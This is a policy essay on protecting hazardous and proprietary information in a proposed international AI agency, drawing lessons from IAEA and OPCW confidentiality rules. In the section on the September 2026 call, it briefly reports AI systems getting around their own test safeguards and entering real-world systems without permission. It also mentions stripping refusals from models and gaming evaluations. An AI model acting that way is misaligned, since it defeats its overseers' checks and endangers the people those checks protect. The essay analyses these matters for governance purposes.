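# Handling hazardous and proprietary information inside an international AI agency

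## What sensitive information would an international AI agency hold?

An international AI agency is a proposed body that would test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, or check that states and companies follow the rules they have agreed for these models. No such agency exists, but national institutes and private firms already do some of the testing. Testers are usually called evaluators. They examine what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards against misuse work. In the process they learn sensitive information, including details of a company's engineering, a government's worries and, occasionally, a working method for causing harm. An agency that served many states would gather such information from all of them, and its staff would come from countries that spy on one another. A company that expected its secrets to reach a rival would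 have good reason to refuse the agency access to its models.

People who propose such an agency usually have two older bodies in mind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons, using a system of accounts, seals, cameras and visits called safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has carried out the treaty banning chemical weapons since 1997, and its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites. These precedents are attractive because states let foreign inspectors into places full of secrets, under confidentiality rules that limit what the inspectors may record and repeat. The analogy is weakest in that testing an AI model can create dangerous knowledge. An evaluator who asks a model to plan an attack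 may get a plan that nobody had written before, whereas an inspector who weighs a drum of uranium produces no such knowledge.

The idea of an international AI agency dates from spring 2023, when OpenAI's cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported it. Within a year the search for a single institution had faded, as the Carnegie Endowment recounted in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Many observers instead expected several overlapping bodies with none in charge, because the problems looked too varied and the great powers too hostile to one another for a single institution. In September 2026 a group of governments cautiously returned to the idea of a single institution.

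### The September 2026 call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. When the Dutch government published its copy a day later, the list included 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa are among them. As one reason for their concern, the signatories cited recent cases in which capable AI systems got around the safeguards of their own tests, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission.

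They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by qualified people with "sufficient access to assess risks". They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. More tentatively, they ask UN member states to start from existing arrangements and "explore creating" a new international body, which commits nobody to a treaty or a budget. The body would write standards, make it possible to check that others follow them, and convene governments whenever a model crosses a capability threshold.

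Each of these requests would involve sharing confidential material with new parties. Sufficient access means some form of access to an unreleased model. A shared incident report may describe a flaw that other companies have yet to fix. Even convening states discloses information, because every government in the room learns that a model with that ability now exists. The statement contains nothing on confidentiality.

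The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc reported. The American and Chinese absences matter most here. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. Most of what an agency would need to see is therefore probably in these two countries. The US government does not think global controls are necessary, while the Chinese government is not opposed to oversight within a UN framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July.

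In November, Britain, France, Japan, six other states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. The declaration does not create an agency, but its signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations and to set up a public repository. The repository might hold stress-test results and red-teaming protocols, which are instructions for attacking a model to find its weak points. Such protocols help attackers as well as defenders. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive", so someone will have to decide which material can be published.

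Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification would let each country pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Whoever does either kind of checking will learn several kinds of information.

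### Five kinds of sensitive information

A **hazardous finding** is a test result, method or model output that could help someone cause serious harm. For example, an evaluator might describe a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus and ask the model what went wrong. If the model correctly identifies the mistake, the transcript contains expert laboratory advice, and leaking it could harm people who had no part in the test. How long the danger lasts depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness. A software flaw loses most of its danger once users install the fix, though some take years to do so, while a method for making a poison may work as well in thirty years as it does now.

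**Proprietary information** covers trade secrets and anything else of commercial value that a company keeps confidential, such as a model's training recipe (which data went in, in what proportions and in what order). Disclosure hurts the company and its investors and helps their competitors. It usually does less harm as the information ages, and in a fast-moving industry the harm can fade within a year or two, because rivals have little use for the recipe of an outdated model. A planned launch date loses its value on the day of the launch, while a technique reused across generations of models stays valuable for longer.

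**Access to models or weights.** Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the company can't monitor its use. Even without the weights, agency staff might hold something worth stealing, such as a password to an unreleased model with its refusals switched off. A thief could use the password to get help that the refusals normally block, and a rival could use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

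A company can cancel a password in a minute, but nobody can recall a copied model file. The theft of a model harms both the company and the public. The company's loss shrinks as newer models appear, but the public's risk shrinks more slowly because the stolen model stays just as capable and the thief can remove its protections. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration acknowledge that protections can be removed from models whose weights are already public, and they mention "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing requests.

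**State secrets.** Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides a current example. It establishes a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government up to 30 days' access before release. Tanner and colleagues describe the National Security Agency as one of the lead bodies. An international agency that tested the same model in the same month might learn that the US government had designated it. From several such designations, its staff might work out which abilities American officials fear, and therefore where American defences are weak. State secrets stay sensitive for a long time, and a leak would mostly harm the state and, in the worst case, the people who supplied its intelligence.

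**The evaluators' own test questions.** Evaluators keep some questions private so that developers can't train models to game the test. For example, a developer who obtained unpublished virology questions and their answer key could train a model to refuse those specific questions, making it look harmless while its underlying ability stayed the same. The evaluator would then have to pay for new questions. The problem is worse for people who relied on the score, because they may not find out that it had stopped measuring the model's ability. A leak like this stays harmful until the evaluator retires the questions.

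These kinds of information overlap. The virology answer key is a testing secret, and it is also a hazard if it contains enough practical detail. A single page may therefore fall under two sets of rules, with the stricter set applying.

### What an owner's consent can settle

Ordinary confidentiality depends on ownership. A company marks its trade secret, decides who may read it, and can release it whenever it likes. If it judges badly, it suffers most of the damage itself. An agency that holds the secret needs little judgement of its own, because it can ask the owner and respect the answer. Much the same applies to a government's state secrets and an evaluator's test questions.

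Hazardous findings do not fit this arrangement. A company may own the model and, by contract, the transcript, and may be willing to publish the transcript out of candour or for publicity. But its consent does not protect the people the method could hurt. They have signed no contract, and nobody could obtain their agreement.

An owner's refusal should not decide whether the agency shares a finding, either. A company with an embarrassing result has an incentive to call it a trade secret, and if the agency left the decision to owners, that label would keep a warning from a health ministry that could act on it. The agency can handle proprietary information by asking who owns it, but for a hazardous finding it has to ask who could use the knowledge to reduce harm and who could use it to cause harm. Someone other than the owner needs to answer those questions.

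Model weights can be both proprietary and hazardous. Companies publish the weights of some models, and they are entitled to give up their own commercial advantage. But if a model has shown a dangerous ability, publishing its weights could also harm other people, and the owner cannot consent to that harm on their behalf.

The agency would be close to useless if it gave everything the highest level of protection, even though this would avoid the work of sorting and the risk of misfiling. Governments would get verdicts that they could not examine, defenders would hear of flaws too late to fix them, and the promise in Paris to publish findings would go largely unfulfilled. The highest level makes more sense as a starting point. Staff could treat every new test output as hazardous until somebody competent has read it, and only then sort it.

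### One test, from request to report

An international AI agency might have to find out whether a company's finished but unreleased model could help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon. Sensitive information would come up at every stage of that assessment.

1. **The request.** The company writes that it would like a test before it launches in six weeks. Outsiders did not know that the model existed, so the letter itself is proprietary information, and anyone who trades the company's shares would pay to read it. If a government makes the request because its intelligence service has noticed something, the reason for asking is a state secret.

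2. **The briefing.** Engineers describe the model's design, the tools it can use and the weak points they already know about. Most of this is proprietary. The list of weak points is a hazardous finding too, because it tells an attacker where to push.

3. **The choice of questions.** The agency takes 300 questions from its private bank and rewrites some of them on the advice of a government laboratory. The questions are a testing secret. The laboratory's advice may contain a state secret, since it shows which step in making a weapon the experts consider hardest.

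4. **The opening of the model.** The company issues a login to a version that does not refuse. Developers and evaluators disagree about how much deeper than this a test needs to go, but even a login is a form of access that the agency must now guard.

5. **The run.** The questions travel to the company's computers, where the company could keep a log of them, so the agency exposes its own secret by using it. Then the answers come back. Most are wrong, vague or available in any textbook; suppose that four are none of these. The four hazardous findings now exist both in the agency's files and in the company's log, and no human being has read them.

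6. **The grading.** Two virologists mark the answers, and their marks make the material more dangerous. An untrained thief who took all 300 answers could not tell which four would work. With the mark sheet, the thief could. A column of ticks and crosses may need closer protection than the transcripts it refers to.

7. **The report.** The agency writes a full account for the company, a shorter one for member governments and a paragraph for the public. The company wants the governments' version to omit the details of its design, which are proprietary. The governments want those same details so that they can check the verdict. The public paragraph contains no method at all, only the statement that the model crossed the agreed threshold. That is enough to tell a thief whose weights are worth stealing and, if the company has launched by then, to tell everyone else which model to ask.

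## How does the IAEA protect what its inspectors learn?

IAEA inspectors find out how much nuclear material a plant holds, where the operator keeps it and how the plant's process works. Some of this knowledge is commercially valuable, and some would help a state that wanted nuclear weapons. Four legal texts, written between 1956 and 1997, control what inspectors may do with it. The rules grew stricter as states gave the inspectors more access.

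### Four layers of law

The oldest rule is in the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty. Article VII forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties. It also forbids them to take instructions from anyone outside the agency, including their own governments. The confidentiality rule applies to individuals and does not specify what the IAEA itself may publish or pass to a member state.

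*The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), known as INFCIRC/66, allows inspectors to share secrets only with the Director General and with colleagues whom the Director General has authorised because their safeguards work requires it. With a few exceptions, the IAEA may not give safeguards information to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, but only as far as the agency's work requires. The Board may publish summary lists of the items under safeguards, but anything further requires the consent of every state directly concerned. When the agency reviews the design of a plant, it may ask only for the minimum information it needs, which limits what could leak.

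INFCIRC/153 of 1972, the standard agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, covers all the nuclear material in a state, whereas INFCIRC/66 applies to particular plants and materials. Its paragraph 5 keeps the need-to-know rule and obliges the IAEA to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It is stricter than INFCIRC/66 about publication, because the IAEA needs both a Board decision and the agreement of the states concerned to publish even a summary of the material under safeguards. Other paragraphs let a state keep its most sensitive design papers on its own premises, provided that inspectors can return to examine them. A state can also ask for a special accounting boundary around a secret step in a process, so that inspectors measure what crosses the boundary without watching what happens inside.

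The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, reproduced in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), is a template for an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its standard safeguards agreement. Article 7 provides for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or restricted routes. A state may request managed access to stop the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect proprietary information. The limits must not keep the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Article 15 obliges the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for confidential information, with rules on handling, staff employment conditions and breaches. The Board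 must approve this regime and review it periodically.

### Secrecy in exchange for access

The protocol responded to a failure in Iraq, where the IAEA had missed a secret weapons programme even though some of the work took place in buildings next to those its inspectors were visiting. The first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) attributes the failure mainly to the safeguards system itself. The standard agreement effectively confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities, and the agency received little information about nuclear work elsewhere in the country.

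The protocol would require a state to describe every building on a nuclear site, name the factories that make centrifuge parts, and submit its nuclear fuel plans for the next ten years. Inspectors could demand entry on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already at the site. Sixty-one states negotiated the text in a committee between July 1996 and April 1997. The second volume of the history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), covers the argument over secrecy meeting by meeting.

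Japan observed that the agency would soon hold far more confidential information, and that the draft contained no mechanism for the promised stringent regime. Spain wanted the text to specify the agency's responsibility if something leaked, though it acknowledged that there had been no problem so far. Germany proposed that each member state treat a breach by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. South Korea suggested an independent commission of a few states to check that inspectors followed the rules. Brazil pointed out that it would be hard to prosecute inspectors who talked after leaving the agency, and argued that the agency should therefore be given less information.

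The IAEA's secretariat accepted that it needed stronger rules but did not want the details in a treaty, because protective measures would need to be updated constantly. Article 15 therefore lists the subjects the regime must cover and leaves the content to the secretariat and the Board. The article does not include the German and Korean proposals.

Delegations also disagreed about which reasons a state could give for requesting managed access. Australia suggested national security and Germany suggested classified information. The Dutch delegation objected that a state could then label whatever it wanted as classified, and the committee settled on the narrower list in Article 7. The state decides which of its information fits that list, for instance as commercially sensitive, but the IAEA decides which activities it must carry out regardless. Greece wanted the article to state the agency's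 power to decide this, but the chairman thought that unnecessary because everyone already understood it that way, so an important power depends partly on the negotiating record. The founders of an AI agency would do better to write this power down, since companies will also disagree with inspectors about what a test requires.

Rosenthal and colleagues write that managed access gave states some of the assurances they had sought as a condition for opening so many places to inspection. They also credit American leadership, shared alarm about Iraq and North Korea, and the willingness of the nuclear-weapon states to accept some of the measures themselves. The promise of secrecy was probably necessary for the agreement, but it was not enough to win over every state. In March 2009, Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico, all with more than one nuclear facility, had still not adopted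 a protocol.

### Inside the secretariat

In February 1997 the secretariat sent the Board a description of its regime for protecting "safeguards confidential information". The Board generally endorsed it in March but asked for improvements, and many members wanted outside experts to help. Further papers followed in November 1997, 1998 and 1999, and a progress report in 2002. Public documents describe the regime only in outline, understandably, since a detailed account of how the agency stores its secrets would help anyone who wanted to steal them.

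The agency also limits its own staff to the information they need for their work. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant and send the swipes to a laboratory, which looks for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Internal guidelines require each sample to stay anonymous throughout the analysis, so a chemist can measure the particles without knowing which country they came from. The people who evaluate that country then match the result to the plant. By June 1997 the agency had collected baseline samples this way from eight enrichment facilities in five states.

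Every employee takes an oath of service on joining. During the negotiations, the secretariat said it was considering penalty clauses in the staff regulations and better physical protection for its files, and the 1998 paper included notices to staff about their obligations. If the IAEA as an organisation breaks its promise to a state, the standard agreement refers the matter to international law. The rules are harder to enforce against individuals. The agency can discipline an employee, but it has no criminal court, and once an inspector retires, it depends on a national prosecutor who may have no law to apply. Article 15 requires procedures for breaches but does not specify the penalty or who should impose it, so Brazil's objection still has some merit.

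*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes an IAEA report stating that there had been no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970 and no complaint from a government under safeguards. Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no violation when they wrote in 2010. That is a good record for four decades, but the evidence comes largely from the agency itself, and a careful spy would leave no evidence. Governments have since made accusations, of which Iran's are the best known.

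### A state's right to refuse an inspector

States can also protect their secrets by refusing particular inspectors. Under Article 11 of the Additional Protocol, the Director General notifies a state when the Board has approved an official as an inspector. The inspector counts as accepted unless the state rejects them within three months. The state can later ask the Director General to withdraw an inspector it had accepted. The article does not require the state to give a reason in either case.

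A government can use its right to reject inspectors to keep out a person whom it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service, without having to prove the suspicion. It can also use the right to remove the specialist who understands its programme best, as the IAEA complained when Iran excluded several experienced inspectors in 2023. The standard agreement provides a partial remedy by allowing the Director General to refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections. Granting this right would hamper an AI agency more, because few people can test a frontier model well and many of them have worked for a company whose models they would be testing.

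### What the state, the Board and the public see

The inspected state learns the most. Article 10 of the protocol requires the IAEA to report its activities to the state within 60 days and its conclusions once a year. If the agency had raised a question, it must also report the answer within 30 days of establishing it. Even these reports can lack detail. When Argentina asked for the analysis behind the conclusions, the secretariat replied that it did not currently report detailed inspection results unless it had found a discrepancy or some other problem.

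The Board receives an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which groups states by the conclusion the agency has reached and leaves out each state's detailed results. The report for 2007 covered 82 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. For 47 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 35, where its evaluation was still under way, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The Board can receive specific information about a single state when the agency's work requires it, typically because something has gone wrong. The public gets a short annual statement of the conclusions.

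Other governments must therefore accept the agency's conclusions without being able to examine most of the evidence. They have done so for decades, partly because the agency publishes its methods. Anyone can read how inspectors weigh a cylinder of uranium, and can judge whether the method is sound.

### When a company claims secrecy

Most sensitive nuclear information belongs to companies, and it reaches the IAEA through a national authority. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rule 10 CFR 75.13 sets out the procedure. Under the NRC's *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a company may ask the NRC not to send the IAEA a particularly sensitive document that it normally keeps confidential. The company must identify the document, or the relevant part, when it submits the information, and give its full reasons.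 The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and also considers that the IAEA is itself bound to protect secrets.

If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the document will remain readily available for IAEA inspectors to examine, and the agency does not keep a copy. The rule also treats withholding a document from the public and withholding it from the IAEA as separate decisions. This separation would suit an AI agency, since inspectors may need to see a company's training recipe even if it is unfit for publication.

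As an exception to the rule, the NRC may decide not to send or show certain information to the IAEA where the safeguards agreements permit. The United States can keep such an exception more easily than most states because it already has nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards voluntarily. If the countries that host the leading AI companies kept a similar power, they might use it to withhold information about the models an AI agency most needed to examine.

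### Inspecting an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. A centrifuge plant raises the proportion by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in fast rotors, which are connected by pipes in groups called cascades. The same technology can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. A centrifuge's design is a trade secret and would save years of work for a state that wanted a weapon, so the operator has good reason to hide the design even from an honest inspector.

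*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017) recounts more than a decade of disagreement among governments and inspectorates about access to the sensitive areas of centrifuge plants. The project itself ran from November 1980 to March 1983 and brought together the IAEA, the European inspectorate Euratom, and six countries with centrifuge technology: the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government, a close partner, would make its own arrangement for the plant at Almelo against their wishes.

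The participants settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel) presents this as the best solution they found for commercial plants, and *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the details. For plants of moderate size, the project expected 12 to 15 routine visits a year for work outside the cascade halls and 4 to 12 for work inside them.

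Outside the halls, inspectors check the plant's uranium accounts, which they can do without knowing how a centrifuge works. They weigh cylinders of uranium entering and leaving the plant, measure the gamma rays that the uranium gives off, and send some samples to a laboratory. Suppose that 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in, at 0.711% uranium-235, and that the plant turns it into product at 5% and leftover "tails" at 0.34%. The plant must then produce about 80 kg of product and 920 kg of tails. The 7.1 kg of uranium-235 in the feed has to reappear as roughly 4.0 kg in the product and 3.1 kg in the tails, apart from small measurement errors and material stuck in the pipes. If the product cylinders contain only 3 kg of uranium-235, the operator has to account for the rest.

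Inspectors also enter the cascade halls, because a balance of this kind could miss a plant secretly reconfigured to make highly enriched uranium. The IAEA wants to detect the production of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month. Operators agreed to let inspectors in within two hours, either on a random day or during a visit the operators already expected. In that time they can cover some equipment but could hardly re-pipe a cascade and clean up afterwards.

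According to the IAEA's guidance for designers of enrichment plants, inspectors in the centrifuge halls compare the pipes with the declared layout and look for extra valves, unexplained pipes leaving the area, and places where someone could add or remove gas. They can also measure enrichment with portable instruments and, in some cases, take swipes. The operator can lay out a fixed inspection route that shows the necessary piping and keeps the centrifuge technology out of view. Curtains and covers are an option only where restricting access to the location would not adequately hide the secret. Sensitive design papers can stay on site in a room sealed by both the IAEA and the state, so that neither can open it unnoticed.

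Inspectors learn a centrifuge plant's flows, enrichment levels and pipe layout, but they do not need to learn what the rotors are made of or how they are built. This protection is incomplete. In some plants the IAEA also compares production with the plant's total enrichment capacity, and anyone who knew that capacity and the number of centrifuges could estimate the capacity of each machine.

The 1983 arrangements also had a gap. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to ordinary reactor grade and remove it, and the declared accounts would still balance. The project did not address this possibility, and according to Boyer and colleagues the IAEA took it up seriously only in 2005. By then inspectors were visiting centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year but had no specific means of detecting such production.

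Boyer and colleagues proposed that operators record every cylinder they connect in a tamper-resistant computer, the "mailbox", and that inspectors arrive at random to compare the record with the plant. They calculated the chance of catching a cheat as

P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r

where T is the number of days on which undeclared cylinders are present, T₀ the number of days on which the operator might try, and r the number of random visits. In their example, an operator with 20% more capacity than it has declared needs 19 days to produce 75 kg of uranium-235 in reactor-grade uranium, out of 351 possible days. A single visit has about a 5% chance of falling in that period. Thirteen visits raise the chance to just over 50%, which meets the IAEA's goal, and they do so without revealing anything more about the centrifuges.

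### Why a model is harder to inspect than a cylinder

Parts of this system would transfer to AI fairly easily. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspections of developers and data centres, modelled on the IAEA's but focused on software and computing resources. Inspectors could count chips, read logs and check that a company was running authorised code. A company might hide hardware or doctor its logs, but nuclear inspectors already look for this kind of cheating.

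Evaluators have to elicit a model's abilities by asking questions, supplying tools and trying again when an answer is poor, because nobody can read those abilities off the weights as an inspector reads a scale. Two competent teams can weigh the same cylinder and get nearly the same number, but they can disagree about the same model because one of them thought of a better way to ask. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the questions were bad, or that the model did not use an ability it has.

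Managed access is harder to agree on for an AI evaluation than for an enrichment plant. At the plant, both sides know beforehand which observations would answer the inspectors' question, so they can plan a route and cover everything else. An AI evaluator often discovers halfway through a test what else it needs to see. INFCIRC/66 also forbids inspectors to operate a facility themselves or direct its staff. Nuclear inspectors can work under that rule because the plant runs without them, but an AI evaluator has to operate the model or tell someone else how to. Missing nuclear material can show up as a shortfall in a plant's accounts, while a model's ability may go undetected unless someone elicits it.

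## How does the OPCW protect what its inspectors learn?

OPCW inspectors spend most of their time in ordinary factories. Of the 229 inspections they completed in 2024, 200 were at industrial sites that handle chemicals for lawful purposes (OPCW, 2025). About 5,000 plants in 80 countries are open to these inspections. Their owners make pesticides, plastics and medicines and compete with one another, and an inspector may visit one company's plant and then a rival's within months. An AI agency would also inspect competing companies, but there would be far fewer of them and each would have more at stake.

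The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, includes 23 paragraphs of rules in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, whereas the IAEA's secretariat kept the details of its secrecy regime out of the Additional Protocol. The OPCW's working procedures are in a longer Policy on Confidentiality, adopted in 1997 and since reissued with amendments (OPCW 2017). Member states can change the policy by a decision of their annual conference, so the procedures can keep up with new technology while the treaty's principles stay fixed.

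### What inspectors may take away

The OPCW annex requires the organisation to request only the minimum information it needs and to specify it as precisely as possible. Agreements for individual plants set out which areas inspectors can enter, which records they can read and how they will take samples. Documents needed only to inspect one plant can stay locked up there. In The Hague, staff store records under codes wherever they can, so that a document does not directly identify the factory it describes.

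The OPCW policy defines information broadly enough to include the dust on an inspector's clothes, since a chemist could analyse it. Inspectors may therefore have to change clothes between areas, clean their instruments, or leave behind a detachable part that has stored information irrelevant to the treaty. If nothing else works, they leave the whole instrument at the plant.

The inspected state receives a list and copies of the material that the inspectors have gathered. Anything not on the list counts as irrelevant to the inspection, and the inspectors must return it or destroy it under the state's supervision. A similar list would suit an AI evaluation, because the company would know exactly which transcripts and documents the evaluators had taken.

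States can take whatever measures they think necessary to protect their secrets, as long as they still demonstrate compliance. They can point out equipment they consider sensitive and suggest ways to cover it, and inspectors must consider the suggestions. If, after full consultation, the two sides still disagree about whether a fact is relevant to compliance, the inspectors can include it in their preliminary findings and the state cannot object. The IAEA has a comparable power, but its protocol does not state it explicitly.

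The final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and inspectors may not record irrelevant information they come across by accident. An inspector who noticed a plant dumping waste in a river would have to leave it out of the notes. States accepted intrusive visits partly because of restrictions like this one, but an AI agency could not safely copy it. An evaluator testing a model's knowledge of viruses might find that it could also break into a hospital's computers, and would not be allowed to record the discovery. The agency would need a rule for unexpected hazards, and companies would need to know about it before they gave evaluators access to their models.

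### Three levels of secrecy

Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it designates it as confidential, or if the Director-General decides that disclosing it would probably harm that state or the working of the treaty. The Director-General must weigh the possible damage, including damage to companies, and any advantage someone might gain, against the needs of verification and the benefits of informing the public. A state may not use the label to conceal a violation or to withhold information that must be given to other members under the treaty.

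Confidential material then gets one of three classifications, which OPCW policy defines by the harm a leak would do to the treaty, a state, a company or a person.

| Classification | Harm from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudicial to their interests | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Inspection reports, agreements for individual plants, unpublished details of production processes |
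| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, customer lists |

A state's annual declarations of its chemical activities can fall into any of the three classification levels, depending on how sensitive the state considers them. An inspector who sees something sensitive that nobody has classified must treat it as Highly Protected until the state decides otherwise. In 2024 the secretariat added a marking, OPCW Official, for everything unclassified. Melono, the organisation's deputy head, presented it as a way to make the marking of documents uniform (*Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2024).

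A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a limit, and the secretariat needs the state's written consent to lower or remove the classification. For example, the OPCW's annual report names only seven of the eight countries that have declared stocks of chemical weapons. It calls the other "a State Party" because that country has asked for its name to be highly protected, even though it is widely understood to be South Korea.

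Staff can create secrets by combining information, so the policy requires a report to carry at least the highest classification of any material in it, and a higher one if the combination is more sensitive than its parts. An AI agency would need the same rule for its mark sheets.

The system is weaker when disclosure would endanger people other than the information's owner. A leaked recipe for a nerve agent would count as serious damage to the treaty's purpose, so the top classification would cover it. But if a state requests or agrees to the release of confidential information that refers to it, the release "may proceed without further consultation". The owner's consent is therefore decisive, which it should not be for a hazardous finding. The OPCW can tolerate this because most of its secrets are commercial or military. An AI agency would need to add a separate review for danger that the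 owner could not waive.

### Who gets to read it

A document's classification determines how carefully staff must guard it, and only those who need to know its contents may open it. Rank alone doesn't give anyone at the OPCW a right to confidential information. Every job has a written description of the access it requires, and access to Highly Protected material also needs written authorisation case by case. The secretariat records who has opened each item and when. Staff normally need a senior colleague's consent to copy a Highly Protected document, and they must number the copies.

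The OPCW's secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. The OPCW annex doesn't let the state veto the clearance, but the notice gives it time to object, for instance because the employee used to work for a rival government's weapons laboratory. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment serves the same purpose, and another part of the treaty lets states refuse them.

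Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave and sets no end date, so the duty continues after the agreement lapses, though a lawyer would no longer have an individual contract to rely on. Five years would probably be long enough to protect an AI company's training recipe, but too short for many hazardous findings.

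The OPCW shares much more with its members than the IAEA does. It must routinely give states the declarations they need to be confident that others are complying. Under its policy, they have an unconditional need to know this information, whatever its classification. Each of the 193 member states must protect what it receives roughly as it would protect comparable secrets of its own. On request, it must also explain how it handles the information and name the people who have received it, though the OPCW has few ways to check the answers.

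This openness lets governments judge one another's compliance instead of relying on an inspectorate's conclusion. It also means that a well-guarded archive in The Hague protects only one of many copies. This is tolerable for declarations, which mainly concern sites, chemicals and quantities. If an AI agency gave every member the transcripts behind its verdicts, those transcripts would be only as secure as the most careless government kept them.

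### After a leak

Suppose a flow diagram from a Belgian pesticide plant turns up at a foreign competitor two years after an OPCW inspection. The plant's owner asks the Belgian government to complain, because an allegation from a member state obliges the Director-General to investigate. Under the OPCW policy, the Director-General begins with a preliminary review. If there is enough evidence for a case, the Director-General notifies the Executive Council, the smaller group of states that oversees the organisation. The Director-General can then also cut a suspect's access to files or suspend their pay.

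The investigators can find a violation if an employee broke the handling rules and created a clear risk of disclosure, for example by leaving the diagram in a hotel room. They do not have to prove that anyone passed it on. They also consider whether the employee acted deliberately, how much damage followed and who gained from it. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send the parties an interim report. The final report comes in a full version for those directly involved and an edited version that any member state can request.

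If the person responsible for a breach still works at the OPCW, the Director-General disciplines them under the staff rules. A former employee can receive a written censure, a ban from future OPCW jobs, or the loss of financial entitlements, such as those in the organisation's own retirement fund. This last penalty may have become harder to use, since the OPCW arranged to join the United Nations pension fund in January 2025, which it does not control.

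International officials normally cannot be prosecuted in national courts for what they did in their official work, but the Director-General can waive this immunity after a serious breach, once an investigation has established who was responsible and that damage resulted. The employee can appeal. Once immunity is waived, a member state with jurisdiction should start proceedings, although the policy lets each state decide whether its law applies. If the former inspector has moved to one of the four countries outside the treaty (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan), the organisation can only encourage that government to act. These rules partly address Brazil's worry about nuclear inspectors who talk after leaving. An AI agency could address it more fully by requiring every member to make such leaks a crime before its citizens could join the staff.

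The Belgian company will get no money from the OPCW, because paragraph 22 of the OPCW annex frees the organisation from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The justification is practical. Members fund the organisation and would have to pay any damages, and one claim over a valuable process might consume a large part of its budget. But the clause leaves the loss with the company, which had no choice about the inspection, and gives the organisation less financial reason to prevent leaks. The objection would be stronger in AI, where the stolen secret might be worth more than the agency itself.

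Another difficulty is that the Director-General runs the secrecy regime, investigates its failures and decides whether to waive immunity. If a leak came from the Director-General's own office, the Director-General would be both investigator and subject of the investigation. The treaty provides a partial remedy in the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission. Belgium could take its case there if it was dissatisfied with the investigation.

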